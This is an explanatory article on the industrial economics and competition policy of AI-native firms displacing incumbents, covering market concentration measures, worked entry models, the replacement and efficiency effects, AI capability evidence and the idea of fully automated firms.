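# How firms built on AI could displace existing firms: industrial economics and competition policy

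## What displacement means and how economists measure it

Displacement is the loss of an established firm's market to more productive rivals. The firm may shrink, sell itself or close. Economists have long treated this as an ordinary part of growth, and in the 1940s Joseph Schumpeter named it "creative destruction". Generative AI raises the issue again because this software, which produces text, images and computer code on request, can do work that firms until recently had to hire office staff to do. A firm organised around such software may serve the same customers at lower cost. Industrial economists, who study how firms compete, can examine whether it then takes those customers from existing firms. Governments can respond to the result mostly through competition policy, which Americans call antitrust.

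An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. An entrant is new to that market but is not necessarily a new firm. For example, a century-old bank that starts selling accounting software is an entrant in that market.

### Four outcomes for an incumbent

People who expect AI to "replace" a company can mean four different things. A firm that runs payrolls for small businesses, for example, may lose market share to a cheaper rival, be bought by another company, close, or survive under its old name after rebuilding its operations with new software, fewer clerks and perhaps different managers. The first three count as displacement only when a more productive rival is the cause, since owners also retire, or sell because the offer is good. The rebuilt firm has not been displaced, because it has kept its market, although a clerk who lost a job in the rebuilding might see little difference.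 A firm can also lose market share while its sales grow, if cheap AI services draw in small businesses that used to do payroll by hand.

Official statistics record closures but miss most other forms of displacement. Under the Census Bureau's *BDS FAQ*, a guide to the US Business Dynamics Statistics, a firm dies only when it and all its establishments (its separate workplaces) cease operations. A company does not count as an exit if it is absorbed by a buyer, loses half its customers but still employs people, or rebuilds itself. A startup is a firm of age zero whose establishments are all new, so the bank with its accounting software does not count as one. The Bureau calculates the entry rate for establishments by dividing the year's new ones by the average number in that year and the year before, and it calculates the exit rate in the same way. It typically publishes a year's data in September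 two years later, so the data for 2026 would appear in the autumn of 2028.

Comprehensive data on entry, exit and churn remain limited, so research on AI has to use other evidence. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, acknowledges this limitation and relies instead on studies of tasks, costs and adoption, which provide only indirect evidence of displacement.

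### AI-native firms, adopters and suppliers

An AI-native firm is one that built its product and its organisation around AI from the start, though researchers define the category differently. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, study start-ups from the accelerator Y Combinator and other venture-backed American companies. They distinguish a process channel, in which AI changes how people work inside the firm, from a product channel, in which AI becomes part of what the firm sells. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, reserve "AI-native" for start-ups that offer new products and services built on generative AI, and call those that use it to automate existing processes "AI-enabled". A new bookkeeping company whose software does nearly all the work, but which sells the same monthly accounts as its competitors, could fit either label. It is probably a more direct threat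 to existing bookkeepers than a start-up with a wholly new product, so a count of AI-native firms that leaves it out could understate the pressure on incumbents.

Incumbents that adopt AI vary more. Surveys can record an insurer as a user of AI whether it has bought its staff a chat assistant or redesigned its claims department around automated decisions. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, distinguishes the invention of AI from its use, in-house capability from outsourcing, and actual activity from investors' perceptions of it, and argues that datasets measuring different aspects can lead to different conclusions. For example, a firm with many AI patents may use little AI in its own back office.

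Suppliers of AI sell the technology, or the inputs to it, to both entrants and incumbents. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips at the base of the supply chain, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Cloud computing companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with the chips and rent out the capacity. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that capacity to train foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that others can adapt to many tasks. Application companies build products on top of the models, such as a tool for drafting contracts, and sell them to users such as law firms. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, count data and data tools as a further layer beneath the models. They find that the largest listed American AI firms were active, on average, in two of five layers in the early 2000s and in three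 to four more recently. These roles can overlap with those of incumbents and entrants. Microsoft rents out computing capacity and is also an incumbent in office software, and a model developer that launches its own contract tool competes with its customers. Each company's price is a cost to the next, so a supplier with few rivals can take much of what its customers gain from AI.

### Turnover, concentration and markups

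Market turnover, the rate at which firms enter, leave and change rank in a market, is the standard measure that comes closest to displacement. Concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in the market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index approaches zero when a market has very many small firms and reaches 10,000 when it has only one. According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), American antitrust agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. A market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent has an HHI of 2,600, so it would count as highly concentrated.

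Now consider a market with two firms, one with two thirds of sales and the other with one third:

66.7² + 33.3² ≈ 4,444 + 1,111 ≈ 5,556

If the two firms are equal, the index is lower:

50² + 50² = 5,000

Suppose the smaller firm is an entrant with lower costs that gradually overtakes the incumbent. The index falls from 5,556 to 5,000 as the two firms' shares become equal, then rises back to 5,556 once the entrant holds two thirds of the market. The index depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which firm holds them. Comparing only the start and end values therefore shows no change, although the incumbent has lost half its share.

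High concentration can therefore go together with high turnover, and some lawyers think this is common in digital markets. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, argues that shares there can shift abruptly because many products are free, switching costs are low, and customers can use several services at once. Hovenkamp cites the growth of TikTok in social media and of Grok and DeepSeek in AI. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, the introduction to a collection on measuring digital competition, add that products change every few months, so this year's share may be a poor guide to next year's. These arguments suggest that a leader can lose its position, but they do not establish that it will. TikTok, for example, grew very large without driving the older social networks out of business. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application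 of Article 102* (2026) put more weight on the forces that hold a leader in place, above all network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it and can tip a market towards one firm. Frost and colleagues cite research in which innovative industries begin with intense competition and become more concentrated as many firms exit, so an industry that looks open in one decade can look closed in the next.

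All these figures depend on how the market is defined. The Department of Justice calculates shares within a "relevant market", which AI products can make harder to define. An AI service that does a small company's books may compete with accounting software, accountants, or both, and economists have to decide which of these belong in the market before they can say whose share has fallen.

A markup is the price of a product relative to the cost of producing one more unit. If a program sells for $30 a month and one more customer costs $3 to serve, the markup is 10. Many rivals tend to push prices down towards costs, but low concentration is a sign of low markups only if customers regard the rivals as interchangeable. A large city may have hundreds of dentists, each with a tiny share of the market, and each can still charge well above the cost of one more check-up because patients dislike changing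 dentist, find it hard to judge the work and will not cross town for a small saving.

A high markup does not prove that a software company makes a high profit. Most of its costs go into development, so it has to charge more than its marginal cost to survive, however many competitors it has. Hovenkamp notes that there is no workable way to include the fixed development costs of an ongoing product in markup measures. AI changes this somewhat, because a company whose application runs on another company's model usually pays for each use. It therefore has a real marginal cost, which the supplier sets. Markups can also rise while customers gain, because an entrant whose costs are far below the incumbent's can charge slightly less and still earn a larger markup.

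To separate changes in technology from changes in competition across the whole economy, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2026), in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, combine data on markups, costs and business dynamism. They measure dynamism by the employment reallocation rate, which tracks the movement of jobs as firms grow, shrink, open and close. Horwich (2026) reports in *Welfare gains from technology substantially reduced by tech-driven rise in market power* that American dynamism declined between 1980 and 2023 while markups rose. The reallocation rate is a rough proxy for turnover in a market, because customers can change supplier long before anyone changes jobs.

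Because a single number can easily mislead, *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard with separate indices for market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching and access to strategic inputs. The weights would differ across technologies and over time. This seems right in principle but leaves a lot to judgement. Two authorities could weight the indices differently for the same market and disagree about whether anything is wrong.

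### What competition law protects

Competition law protects the competitive process, and through it the buyers who benefit from lower prices and better products. It does not guarantee any firm its customers. A rival does not break competition law merely by taking an incumbent's market with a better or cheaper product, even if the incumbent is seriously harmed.

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first guidelines on abuses that exclude competitors and, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, withdrew its 2009 guidance. Under the guidelines, holding a dominant position is lawful, and Article 102 does not prevent less efficient competitors from leaving the market as a result of "competition on the merits". This applies to a dominant firm with weaker rivals.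 Many AI entrants are instead small firms gaining on a larger incumbent, and Article 102 does not restrict them because it applies only to dominant firms.

A dominant firm abuses its position under EU law when its conduct departs from competition on the merits and is capable of shutting rivals out. The European Commission need not prove direct harm to consumers or, for most kinds of abuse, intent. It treats misleading public authorities or misusing legal proceedings to keep competitors away as a strong sign of abuse. It can also meet both parts of the test by showing that the conduct could exclude a hypothetical competitor that is as efficient as the dominant firm but lacks its dominant position. When technology is changing costs, this comparison helps distinguish a firm that lost because its costs were too high from one that would have lost even with the best technology available.

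American statutes also target conduct. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) lists the main prohibitions: the Sherman Act forbids monopolisation, attempts to monopolise, and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair methods of competition.

Merger control is one of three kinds of tool that authorities have. It lets them examine a purchase and block it or attach conditions, usually before the parties complete it. The American agencies presume that a merger is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, in a highly concentrated market. The Global Legal Post reports that the agencies decided to keep the 2023 guidelines containing that presumption under the second Trump administration. A separate rule allows some mergers with firms that would otherwise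 fail.

Rules against exclusion and collusion cover what firms do, alone or together, and authorities generally enforce them after the conduct has occurred. AI makes some new forms of collusion possible, and the OECD expects the risk to be greater where competitors use the same pricing software or rely on a common model provider.

Finally, some jurisdictions impose duties on firms they designate as especially powerful, without waiting for an abuse. The European Union's Digital Markets Act does this for large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers".

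### Three predictions

One prediction is that new firms built around AI will undercut incumbents that cannot reorganise in time, and will take their markets. A second is that incumbents will keep their markets by adopting the same AI and combining it with their existing customers, data, licences and brands. A third is that competition will force both groups to give up most of their gains from AI, and that the profits will go to the suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models.

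These outcomes would look different in the data. If new firms win, turnover among firms rises and incumbents lose share, whether the HHI rises or falls. If incumbents adopt AI and stay, the leading firms remain the same but their costs and staffing change. If AI suppliers take the profits, the leading firms may or may not change, but margins will be thin among the firms that use AI and wide among those that sell it.

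The disagreement depends on a few questions, and the answers may well differ between industries such as banking and translation. How large is the advantage of building a firm around AI from the start, and how long does an incumbent need to copy it? Can entrants overcome the obstacles beyond technology that the OECD lists, which are brand recognition, distribution channels and regulatory complexity, before the incumbent catches up? Will AI suppliers compete hard enough to keep AI cheap for other firms, or will a few of them control an input that both entrants and incumbents need?

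## The case that new firms built around AI will replace existing ones

The argument that new firms will replace existing ones starts from the claim that AI lets a small team do work that used to need a large one, so a newcomer can enter a market cheaply and serve customers at lower cost. An incumbent could use the same technology, but it gains less from switching than an outsider does and has more to reorganise. Competition then pushes the price down until firms with high costs lose money and leave. The conclusion depends on every step. For example, if incumbents could switch as cheaply as newcomers can start, AI would lower costs across the industry without displacing existing firms.

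### Small teams and cheap entry

A payroll company used to need developers to write its software, clerks to handle unusual cases, people to answer the phone and specialists to follow changes in tax law, so it needed thousands of customers to cover their salaries. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a firm's average cost is about as low as it can get. The OECD argues that AI reduces it, because smaller teams can now handle customer support, compliance monitoring and forecasting. A new firm can also rent a general-purpose model and adapt it. For example, a start-up might do this to let clients ask its financial analysis software questions in plain language.

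The OECD cites an estimate that an AI agent handles a customer enquiry for $0.25 to $0.50, against $3 to $6 for a human agent, though the estimate comes from Teneo, a company that sells such systems. It also describes an experiment with more than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, improved the performance of the weaker consultants by 43 per cent and that of the best by 17 per cent. If AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, an entrant can compete without the senior staff that an incumbent spent years recruiting. The incumbent's junior staff would improve too, however, so this result helps entrants only where the cost of expertise kept them out.

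AI may also help new firms win customers. The OECD expects AI search and recommendation tools to make suppliers easier to compare, which would help little-known firms, provided the tools do not steer buyers towards familiar names.

The costs of adopting AI are harder on some firms than others. The OECD lists spending on data infrastructure, cloud services, security, staff training and adapting older systems. Small firms have less money to pay for the first few of these in advance. Older systems are mainly a problem for incumbents, since new firms don't have any.

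Much of the OECD's evidence concerns models that are now old. In one trial it cites, experienced programmers took about 19 per cent longer when they used the coding assistants of early 2025. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks models' progress since then by their time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons at 50 per cent reliability are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held for another year, the horizon would grow about tenfold. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the latest models can already complete tasks that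 take a human expert about a working week, where the answer can be checked.

Better models also save their users time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it does not show how much time either saves over working without AI, but it suggests that a team's output can rise considerably when it switches to a better model.

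The results are weaker where answers cannot be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the gap to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful answers and is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. According to Faisal, METR rated the model Opus 5.5 as borderline on this task, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model fell clearly short. However, METR has few judgement tasks, and most of the human completion times in its new set are estimates.

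Ordinary office work may be harder for AI than METR's main tasks suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that models complete there 80 per cent of the time. Faisal puts the results at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

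This gap matters more to the argument about small teams in some markets than in others. A payroll run has a right answer, and software can check most of it against tax tables, but there is no such check for advice on whether to buy a competitor. The argument also does not require AI to work alone. Five people who review the difficult cases while software does the rest could undercut a firm of fifty, and their judgement would fill the gap that METR and Hong found.

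### One incumbent and one entrant

A simple market shows how much damage a cheaper rival can do. Suppose the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units sold, so that each extra unit lowers the price by 1. One incumbent supplies the whole market, and each unit costs it 60 to produce. Its profit before fixed costs is

(100 − Q − 60) × Q = (40 − Q) × Q

which is highest when Q is 20. The incumbent therefore sells 20 units at a price of 80 and earns 20 × 20 = 400.

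An AI-native entrant then arrives with a unit cost of 50. Assume the two firms compete in quantities, so each chooses how much to sell given what the other sells, and the price settles where buyers take the total. If the entrant sells qₑ, the incumbent does best by selling (40 − qₑ) / 2. If the incumbent sells qᵢ, the entrant does best by selling (50 − qᵢ) / 2. Both conditions hold only when the incumbent sells 10 and the entrant sells 20, which lowers the price to 70. Before fixed costs, the incumbent earns 10 × 10 = 100 and the entrant earns 20 × 20 = 400. With costs only a sixth lower, the entrant has taken two thirds of the market and three quarters of the incumbent's profit.

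Whether the incumbent stays depends on its avoidable fixed costs, such as rent and managers' salaries, which do not vary with output but end if the firm leaves. If these costs exceed 100, the incumbent loses money by staying, so it leaves. The entrant then has the market to itself and raises the price to 75. Customers still pay less than the original 80, but more than they paid while both firms were competing. Money that the incumbent has already spent and cannot recover does not affect the decision. A software company that finished writing its product years ago may therefore stay in the market for a long time against a cheaper rival.

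The table gives the possible outcomes, including one in which the incumbent adopts the new method. Profits are before fixed costs and any cost of reorganising.

| Situation | Price | Incumbent sells | Incumbent earns | Entrant sells | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent alone, unit cost 60 | 80 | 20 | 400 | – | – |
| Entrant arrives with unit cost 50 | 70 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 400 |
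| Incumbent leaves | 75 | – | – | 25 | 625 |
| Incumbent stays and cuts its cost to 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 278 | 16.7 | 278 |

The model of competition in quantities fits firms that have to commit to a capacity, such as a number of trained staff. Software can often serve extra customers immediately, in which case the firms may compete on price instead. If their products were identical, the entrant could charge just under 60, sell about 40 units and earn about 400, while the incumbent would sell nothing. Customers rarely regard two suppliers as identical, so most markets probably fall somewhere between the results for quantity and price competition.

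An innovation is drastic if it lowers costs so far that its owner can charge the monopoly price without being undercut by the old producers. A monopolist with unit cost c in this market charges (100 + c) / 2. The incumbent cannot profitably sell at 60 or below, so the entrant can charge its monopoly price if (100 + c) / 2 is at most 60, which means a unit cost of 20 or less. At a unit cost of 20, the entrant charges 60, sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

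Cutting unit cost from 60 to 20 with AI would be difficult. If wages make up half the incumbent's unit cost, a rival with no staff and free AI would still have a unit cost of 30. Removing labour costs could be drastic on its own only where they make up at least two thirds of unit cost, so translation agencies are more exposed than airlines. However, an innovation that is not drastic can still drive the incumbent out. Against a rival with a unit cost of 30, the incumbent would sell about three units and earn about 11, which would cover hardly any fixed costs.

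### Why an incumbent might not switch

Kenneth Arrow gave a reason why an incumbent might keep its old method while a rival uses a better one. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he showed that a secure monopolist gains less from a cheaper production process than a firm without a monopoly would, because the new profit partly replaces profit the monopolist already earns. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

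In the example, an unthreatened incumbent that cuts its unit cost to 50 raises its profit from 400 to 625, a gain of 225. The entrant has no existing profit in this market, so it gains the full 400 it would earn. If the new method costs 300 to develop, the entrant will develop it and the incumbent will not, even though both understand it equally well. Arrow compared the incumbent with an inventor who licenses the method to a competitive industry, and in this example that inventor also happens to gain 400. Competing producers with unit costs of 60 would sell 40 units at 60, and the inventor could charge them a royalty of up to 10 a unit, or 400 in all.

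The replacement effect is strongest where the incumbent earns a large profit from the old method. A law firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when software does in minutes what an associate did in a day. A bookkeeper with hundreds of local competitors has little profit to protect, so this effect gives little reason to delay adopting AI.

Arrow's result also depends on the incumbent not expecting an entrant. An incumbent that does expect one may adopt early to keep it out, because a monopoly earns more than two competitors together. Economists call this the efficiency effect. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, Arrow's ranking can also reverse when the innovation is a new product that competes with the old one. In one of its models, a monopolist that already sells the old product has more reason to innovate than an outsider that would have to compete with that product, but only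 if the new product is of higher quality. Arrow's case fits an AI system that offers a cheaper way to run the same payroll, but it may not fit an AI service that gives a small business financial advice it could never get from its payroll company.

Once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent has lost its old monopoly profit, and adopting the new method would raise its profit from 100 to about 278. It therefore keeps the old method if reorganising costs more than about 178, with any one-off expense spread over the period in which it earns these profits. That is less than the 225 it stood to gain as an unthreatened monopolist, because the saving now applies to fewer sales. If its avoidable fixed costs are above 100, it would leave the market rather than keep the old method, and the most it would pay to reorganise is lower still. With avoidable fixed costs of 120, for example, it would pay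 no more than about 158.

Incumbents, however, can rent the same models as any start-up, often on the same day and at the same price. If that were all they needed, reorganising would cost almost nothing and both firms in the example would have a unit cost of 50. The incumbent's profit would fall from 400 to 278, but it would still hold half the market. The case for new firms therefore depends heavily on the cost of everything an incumbent has to change besides the software.

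Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark offered the best-known account of why that cost can be high. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), they distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together. Their example was a maker of large ceiling fans facing the arrival of the portable fan, which has a familiar blade, motor and housing but fits them together differently. A company's departments, habits of communication and ways of solving problems come to mirror the product it already makes, so its engineers tend to miss a change in the arrangement or treat it as a small change in one of the parts. Henderson and Clark used this to explain why established makers of chipmaking equipment repeatedly lost their lead.

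In the case of AI, the rented model is a component, and the arrangement is how work moves through the firm. Suppose an insurer passes each claim from a clerk to an assessor to a supervisor. It can save each of them half an hour by giving them an AI assistant, but the claim still waits a week between desks. A new insurer could let software settle simple claims at once and send only the doubtful ones to a person. To copy that, the older insurer would have to change who may approve a payment, what its supervisors do and how it measures their work. Some of the people in charge of the change would lose their jobs as a result.

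This seems a serious obstacle for firms that copy others' use of AI, but Henderson and Clark described a tendency, not a law. The insurer's managers can see what the entrant is doing and can hire people who have done it before. The advantage of a fresh start also wears off. A company that arranged its work around the models of 2024 may have had awkward routines of its own by 2026, built to catch mistakes that newer models no longer make.

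Clayton Christensen gave a different explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Some new products start out worse by the standards of an incumbent's best customers but cheaper or simpler, so they sell to people at the bottom of the market or outside it. The incumbent's managers listen to their best customers, invest where margins are highest and sensibly ignore the new product. If the product improves faster than customers' needs grow, it eventually satisfies the best customers too, and by then the entrant has years of experience. Christensen called such innovations disruptive.

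An AI bookkeeper that mishandles unusual transactions would fit this pattern. A large company would refuse it, but it might appeal first to a sole trader who would otherwise use a spreadsheet. The pace of improvement that Kinniment and colleagues report suggests that such a product could soon win larger customers, at least for work with checkable answers. But Christensen also argued that incumbents usually win when an innovation improves a product in ways their best customers already want. If a bank's largest clients ask for faster loan decisions and AI provides them, the bank has a strong reason to adopt it. The theory therefore supports displacement only where AI products begin in the part of the market incumbents care about least.

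### How competition removes high-cost firms

An incumbent that does not switch need not disappear at once. In *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (1992), Hugo Hopenhayn modelled an industry of many small firms whose productivity changes partly by chance. A newcomer pays a sunk cost to enter and only then learns how productive it is. Every firm also pays a fixed cost in each period it stays open, and it leaves if the future earnings it expects, given its current productivity, are worth less than closing. Firms therefore leave when their productivity falls below a certain level, called the exit threshold.

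The productivity a firm needs to survive depends on the cost of entry. When entry becomes cheaper, more firms try to enter, prices fall, and some firms that used to survive no longer can. If AI makes entry cheaper, as the OECD claims, it therefore affects even firms that never compete directly with an AI-native rival. Even if the newcomers were on average no more productive than existing firms, more of them would enter, and the least productive firms would have to close.

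Firms in Hopenhayn's model also think ahead, which can delay their exit. If the incumbent in the example has avoidable fixed costs of 120, it loses 20 in each period after the entrant arrives. It may accept these losses for a while if it expects to lower its costs or thinks the entrant will fail. Expecting the entrant to fail may be reasonable, since young firms in the model typically close more often than old ones because the old ones have already survived several rounds of selection.

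The model assumes that productivity comes by luck and that firms cannot choose to adopt a better method, which is an important gap when applying it to AI. Selection removes firms with high costs whatever their age, so an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department outlasts an AI-native one that pays too much for its AI models. Predicting that the survivors will be new requires a further reason why old firms fail to lower their costs, such as Arrow's or Henderson and Clark's.

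Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built such a reason into *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992). Firms in their model compete to invent the next improvement. The winner earns a monopoly profit until somebody else invents a better one and takes its place. The current monopolist does no research, because of the replacement effect, so every improvement comes from an outsider and every improvement displaces an incumbent. The value of an innovation is roughly

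value = yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly rate of replacement)

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an innovator that earns a profit of 400 a year and that nobody will ever replace has a business worth 400 / 0.05 = 8,000. If the yearly rate of replacement is 20 per cent, the value falls to 400 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 1,600.

Rapid progress in AI therefore both encourages and discourages entry, because it gives outsiders more chances to overtake an incumbent but shortens the time each can expect to stay ahead. An investor who expects next year's models to let another start-up do the same work at half the cost may not finance a start-up this year. The model also leaves out most of what might protect an incumbent, such as a brand, licence or customer list. The incumbent in the model can keep its place only by inventing, which it has no reason to do. If incumbents can buy the improvement or adopt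 it cheaply, growth continues without new firms regularly replacing the leaders.

### Firms whose workers can be copied

The most extreme version of the case drops the small human team. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines companies in which AI systems do all the work, including management. Patel, a podcaster who developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that people focus too much on how clever a single AI might be and too little on the fact that it is digital.

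Unlike a company today, an automated firm could run thousands of copies of its best engineer, each with the same skill and experience, and could copy whole teams that had worked well together. It could also fill every management post with copies of its chief executive, so that the same mind reviewed every product and answered every customer. The copies could pass what they learned back to a central system, which would hold far more information about the business than any human chief executive can. Patel argues that human companies struggle to recreate their culture in a new branch, but a successful automated firm could copy itself into another industry and improve from there.

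If this worked, the cost of labour would fall to the cost of computing, and in labour-intensive industries the innovation could well be drastic. Patel expects such firms to grow much larger than today's because they would spend less on coordinating their work. But one company need not take over the whole economy, because a firm that plans everything internally still needs profits and losses to find out when its plans are wrong, and a very large firm might lose that feedback.

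The argument depends on AI that can do basically anything a human can, and Patel was only "25% sure" that it roughly described how such firms would work. The models that Hong tested in late 2026 could not yet meet one research organisation's standard for its staff. Firms cannot copy good judgement until a model has it, and copying a manager with poor judgement would repeat the same mistakes in every department. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, describes a slower start. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks and without much success, and automated management spreads over the following years.

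Even with sufficiently capable AI, copying would give a firm an advantage only if its rivals could not make the same copies. If a supplier rents an equally good artificial engineer to every firm, they all get cheaper engineering and none gains an advantage. Patel accepts a version of this point and expects intellectual property and industry-specific data to become the main protection against competitors. For example, General Motors could clone engineers as skilled as Tesla's, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving data used to train it.

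Patel's main example of an automated firm is Google, which already has the products, the data and the money for computing. A start-up would lack these. The essay makes a strong case that automated firms would outcompete firms run by people, but a much weaker case that the automated firms would be new.

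## The case that existing firms will adopt AI and keep their markets

The case for existing firms is that they can rent the same AI as any start-up, and they already have the customers, licences and trust that a start-up still has to acquire. On this view, an incumbent doesn't need to be first with AI, or even especially good at it, as long as it adopts AI before an entrant can build the rest of a business.

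### What an incumbent would pay to stay alone

An incumbent under threat also has a strong motive to act. Suppose an inventor holds a patent on technology that lowers unit cost to 50, and will sell the patent to the highest bidder. The bidders are the incumbent, whose unit cost is 60, and the entrant that wants its market. Only the winner can use the technology, and the entrant stays out if it doesn't get the patent.

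If the incumbent wins the auction, it remains alone in the market and earns 625. If it loses, it faces the cheaper entrant and earns 100. The most it will bid is therefore

625 − 100 = 525

The entrant earns 400 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it will bid no more than 400. The incumbent wins.

This is the efficiency effect. A monopolist earns 625, while the two competitors together earn 100 + 400 = 500, so competition would reduce total profit by 125, which is the gap between the bids. Buyers are worse off when the incumbent wins, because they pay 75 instead of 70.

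The replacement effect weakens an incumbent's incentive to adopt. An unthreatened incumbent gains only 225 from the same technology, because it earns 625 with it and 400 without it. Once a rival may get the technology, the incumbent still earns 625 with it but only 100 without it, so its gain from adopting rises to 525.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this argument in 1982, and Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, sets out its assumptions. One is that the entrant can enter the market only with the patent. If it could also enter with the old method, whichever firm held the patent would earn 400 and the other would earn 100. Each would then bid 300, and the incumbent would have no advantage. The bids are also equal for a drastic innovation, such as one that lowers unit cost to 20, because the winner earns 1,600 and the loser earns nothing.

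The result also depends on an auction that the highest bidder is sure to win. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when research spending only raises the chance of a discovery, the incumbent invests less than the entrant in a drastic innovation. The incumbent goes on earning 400 until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. For smaller innovations, either firm may invest more. Gilbert also cites a 1985 result by John Vickers that in an industry with several identical incumbents, a newcomer will outbid any one of them for a small enough cost saving. An accountant with hundreds of local competitors, for example, gains almost nothing by keeping out one more.

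Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, also objected that if firms can resell patents, the better inventor wins the race and the two firms then strike a deal to avoid competing. The market still ends up with a single producer, but the entrant is as likely to buy out the incumbent as the reverse.

### When every firm can rent the technology

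An incumbent would struggle to buy exclusive use of a general-purpose AI model. The developer would lose its sales to every other customer, and the entrant could still buy a similar model from another developer. In the example, both firms then have a unit cost of 50 and earn about 278 each.

The incumbent can still buy the entrant. The combined firm would earn 625, so the incumbent would pay up to 347 for a rival that earns 278. But another start-up can then rent the same AI. Buying two entrants at 278 each would leave the incumbent with 69 of its 625, and buying a third would put it at a loss. Buying entrants therefore protects an incumbent only if something other than AI limits how many firms can enter.

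Existing firms can easily rent AI, but the savings may at first be modest. OpenAI describes a customer, HSP Gruppe, where 755 people used ChatGPT each week in the first half of 2026. In a staff survey, 63.5 per cent of respondents said that it saved them at least two hours a week, or a twentieth of a 40-hour week, and 25.7 per cent said at least five hours. The company's chief executive, Carsten Schulz, said that it had found 88 tasks to automate but that the real question was how to redesign its processes. Redesigning processes is slow, for the reasons Henderson and Clark gave, so the case for incumbents depends on their other assets giving them time to do it.

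### Assets that AI does not supply

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, explained why firms that innovate often earn little from it while imitators and customers benefit. When imitation is easy, he argued, the profits may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things a firm needs to profit from a technology. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, gives two examples of latecomers that did well: Apple's iPod, which was not the first MP3 player, and Pfizer's Lipitor, which overtook an earlier cholesterol drug from Merck.

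How easily rivals can copy an invention depends on the law and on the kind of knowledge involved. Patents protect new drugs well, and tacit knowledge is hard to copy because it is hard to write down. Much of what an AI-native service firm invents is probably easier to copy, since rivals can observe it and hire the firm's former staff. Teece noted in 2018 that cloud companies were already renting out AI, and argued that firms using freely available technology have to assemble valuable complements of their own.

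A complement favours incumbents only if entrants struggle to get it. Accountants need electricity, for example, but this doesn't favour established firms because start-ups can buy it too. Customer relationships are harder to obtain, partly because switching suppliers takes technical work. A business that changes its payroll provider has to move years of records and rebuild the links to its bank and its accounting software. AI should make this cheaper, since a computer can largely check the results of converting records and rewriting code. The investors Haber and Rampell consider a more extreme possibility, in which customers write their own software and stop paying for products such as Salesforce, which has a gross margin of 80 per cent, but they had not seen this happen at the time.

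Personal trust may protect existing firms better than technical barriers to switching do. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) mentions a senior accountant whose tax preparation fell from 180 hours to 15 in a year, and who used some of the time saved to telephone every client and go through their returns. This is one case, which the system's own developers chose to publicise, but it suggests that AI can strengthen relationships based on advice while weakening those based on awkward file formats, which would make it a greater threat to software companies than to accountants.

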